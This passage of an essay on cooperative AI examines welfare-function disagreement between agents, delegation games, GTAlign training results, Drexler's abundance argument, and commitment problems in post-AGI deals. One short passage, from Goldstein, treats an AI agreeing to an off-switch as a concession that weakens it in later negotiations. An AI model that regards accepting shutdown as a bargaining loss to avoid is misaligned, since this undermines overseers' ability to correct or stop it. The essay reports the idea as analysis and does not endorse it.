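The same disagreement can stop AIs trained by different developers from cooperating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two agents each choose B or S. Their payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. Both choosing B maximizes the sum of the payoffs, while both choosing S maximizes the lower payoff (maximin). Using a shared coin toss to pick between these outcomes maximizes the product of the expected payoffs (Nash welfare), which are (3, 1.5). If one developer trains its agent to maximize the sum and the other trains for maximin, the agents choose differently and both get zero.

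Welfare functions still narrow down the options. If the outcomes were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no welfare function that treats the agents alike would pick (1, 11), because it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every such function would accept a fair coin toss. Problems arise in games where the agents' positions differ and each can support its preferred outcome with a reasonable principle.

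Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the paired agents usually cooperated. In two games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse when both had learned the same welfare function and much worse when they had learned different ones. In one game, an agent treated its partner's attempts to follow another welfare function as cheating and punished them.

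Each agent then received a list of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different function, it picked again from its own list. Coordination failed only when the two lists had no function in common.

But flexibility is easy to exploit. If an agent accepts either of two welfare functions and its partner accepts only its own favorite, the agent will end up following the partner's favorite. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agent accept fewer welfare functions, and if both do, the agents may fail to cooperate at all. The games were small, and each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly, so real negotiators would probably find agreement harder.

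### Aligned AIs that fail to cooperate

An AI can serve its own stakeholder faithfully and still cooperate badly with other AIs. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two problems that arise when people delegate to AIs. In a *control* problem, an AI doesn't do what its principal (the person it acts for) wants. In a *cooperation* problem, the AIs don't work well together. Either problem can arise because preferences differ or because an AI isn't competent enough.

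In an example adapted from the paper, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each. Suppose each car chooses what is best for its own passenger. Each then takes the motorway whatever the other does, because the motorway is worth at least 3 and the coastal road only 2. Both passengers therefore get 3. If the cars had tossed a coin to decide which took the motorway, each passenger could have expected 4.

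The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every AI is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly competent on its own, a game's only stable outcome can be almost as bad for the principals as the worst possible one. This can happen even when the AIs' preferences are nearly identical.

Even if the AIs also cooperate perfectly, they may not maximize the sum of their principals' utilities. They maximize the sum of their own utilities, and the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals. But each AI may use a different scale from its principal, which has the same effect as changing that principal's weight in the sum. Interpersonal comparison therefore remains a problem even when everyone agrees about what A and B want.

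Training a single AI to weigh several parties' welfare avoids the coordination problem, and Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this with GTAlign. Besides training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the square root of the product, they trained versions on the user's welfare alone, the model's alone, and an equally weighted sum. These are the average results over four sets of test questions:

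| Trained on | User's welfare | Model's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| User's welfare alone | 0.584 | 0.531 |
| Model's welfare alone | 0.414 | 0.782 |
| Sum | 0.482 | 0.752 |
| Square root of the product | 0.540 | 0.751 |

Training on the product instead of the sum raised the user's welfare by 12% and barely lowered the model's. That fits the argument that the product favors whoever is doing worse. But the model trained on the product also has a higher *sum*, 1.29 against 1.23, and its sum is higher on all four test sets. Training on the sum evidently didn't maximize it, so some of the difference may reflect how well each training run went.

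The two welfare scores also overlap by design. Answer quality makes up 50% of the user's welfare and 40% of the model's, and shorter answers raise both. Another 40% of the model's welfare comes from reasoning in the required format and setting up the game correctly. The 11.3% improvement in users' ratings was relative to a model trained to imitate good answers. The three people who rated the answers didn't see any from the models trained on the sum or on the user's welfare alone, so the ratings don't show that training on the product caused the improvement.

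GTAlign shows that a model can learn to give answers that score well by two related measures, but it doesn't test whether anyone would choose to take part. By the paper's numbers, users would on average do better with the model trained only for them, which scores 0.584 on their welfare. If a competitor offered that model, it would be the users' outside option. The company that runs the model could also shift the balance in its own favor after training, because the method lets it edit the payoffs midway through the model's reasoning, for example when it changes its prices.

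### Whether abundance blunts greed

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that parties have reason to cooperate when AI is about to multiply resources, because sharing in the growth matters much more than getting the largest share. With a thousandfold increase, even half of the new total would make a party vastly richer than it is today.

Under logarithmic utility, however, having 90% of the resources instead of 50% adds log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to a party's utility, whatever the total. Growth increases what a party gains from a peaceful split, from 0.41 when resources grow 1.5-fold to 6.91 when they grow 1,000-fold, but it doesn't reduce the extra gain from having a larger share. So whether growth discourages greed depends on whether a party that tries to get a larger share could lose its part of the growth.

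Suppose A and B each start with 0.5 units. They can split the new total equally, or A can try to grab 90% of it. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which the grab is worth trying.

| A's utility | What A has if the grab fails | Resources grow 1.5-fold | Resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Its original 0.5 units | 41% | 92% |
| Logarithmic | 10% of the new total | 73% | 73% |
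| Linear | Its original 0.5 units | 29% | 56% |
| Linear | 10% of the new total | 50% | 50% |

Drexler's argument works well if a failed grab means that A misses out on the growth, perhaps because the fight prevents it. If the growth happens anyway and the loser gets a tenth of it, abundance makes no difference to A's decision about whether to attempt a grab. Drexler also mentions that conflict could destroy far more than a grab would gain, which would make grabs less attractive. But growth alone doesn't guarantee that conflict would be that destructive.

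Drexler also thinks that the logarithm understates his case. Most people would care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although both steps raise the logarithm equally. If so, the prize does shrink as resources grow. But he says it is important that people face a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold increase equals about seventeen successive 1.5-fold increases, and a party that judges each step separately may find a grab tempting every time.

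Status is another limit, because only one party can be the richest, however much everyone has. Drexler thinks abundance can ease this somewhat, since everyone can live well even when wealth is very unequal, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". A party may also want more resources because it fears what a rival could do with them. Drexler argues that good defenses could keep a poorer party safe, but says this needs further investigation.

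The larger difficulty is that some parties may value resources in proportion to how much they get. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people values the last galaxy as much as the first. Forethought argues that two such parties will usually gain little from trade, unless they can find a use for the same resources that satisfies both. It also suggests that wealth could make such preferences more common, because people may first satisfy the desires whose returns diminish quickly, then spend the rest on those whose returns diminish slowly or not at all. Abundance could then move people from the table's logarithmic rows to its linear ones.

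### Keeping to the deal

A deal that benefits everyone when they sign it may not benefit everyone later. The standard account of this comes from the study of war. War is puzzling because it destroys things the two sides could have divided. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the account to conflict between people and AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans, but the account also fits states that share an AI.

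Suppose two sides are dividing a pot worth 1, and a war would destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any deal that gives them more than 0.4. But if each believes its chance is 70%, each demands at least 0.56, and no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common when AI is involved, because it is hard to estimate the chance of victory from test scores and both sides may bluff. The bets that make an AI efficient when stakeholders disagree don't remove this danger, since a party whose forecasts turn out wrong loses influence and has more reason to leave.

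Deals can also fail when both sides agree on the odds but expect them to change. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%, and a second pot worth 9 will then become available. If B fights now, the winner gets both pots, less 20%, so war is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to B. If B waits, A can later demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the second pot, leaving B with at most 2.52. Even if A gives B the whole first pot, B gets at most 3.52, so B prefers to fight now. An even split of both pots would give each side 5. A would gladly promise this, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it became stronger.

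In this example, growth causes the war. A could compensate B in advance if the second pot were worth no more than five times the first, but it is worth more, so nothing A can hand over today is enough. The abundance Drexler describes helps parties that can make binding promises, but when power is shifting, it may make peace harder for parties that can't.

Some deals change the parties' power in later negotiations. Goldstein's example is an AI that agrees to have an off-switch and so becomes weaker in every later negotiation. States that agree to divide computing power face a similar problem, because whoever gets more may be able to demand better terms next time.

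Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that rivals should therefore make some deals early, while they don't know who will win. In its model, the United States and China have logarithmic utility. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000 units of resources, and the other will have 1. If the odds are even, this gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each 5,000 is far better for both.

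As the odds become less even, the stronger side's outside option improves:

| US chance of winning | US outside option | China's outside option | Share of resources left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

At 90%, both countries would still accept an even split, but Nash bargaining would give the United States about 88% of the resources. Above about 92%, the United States would reject an even split, and would gain by breaking an agreement it had already made to split evenly.

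Forethought considers several ways to make such a deal last. The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, but one of them might secretly build a decisive advantage. They could agree for a limited period and then renegotiate, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed after 30 years. But the new terms would reflect each side's power then, so both would have a reason to race for a stronger position before the old terms ran out.

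Each side could also hand retaliation over to an AI that would carry it out even when doing so no longer served its owner. The other side would then have to verify what that AI would do. Or the two sides could build an enforcer together, such as a neutral military force run by AI systems that both had helped to design. Any enforcer strong enough to work would be worth capturing, though Forethought thinks AI systems could in principle be harder to corrupt than human officers and easier to inspect. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work between great powers, but is "more hopeful than not".
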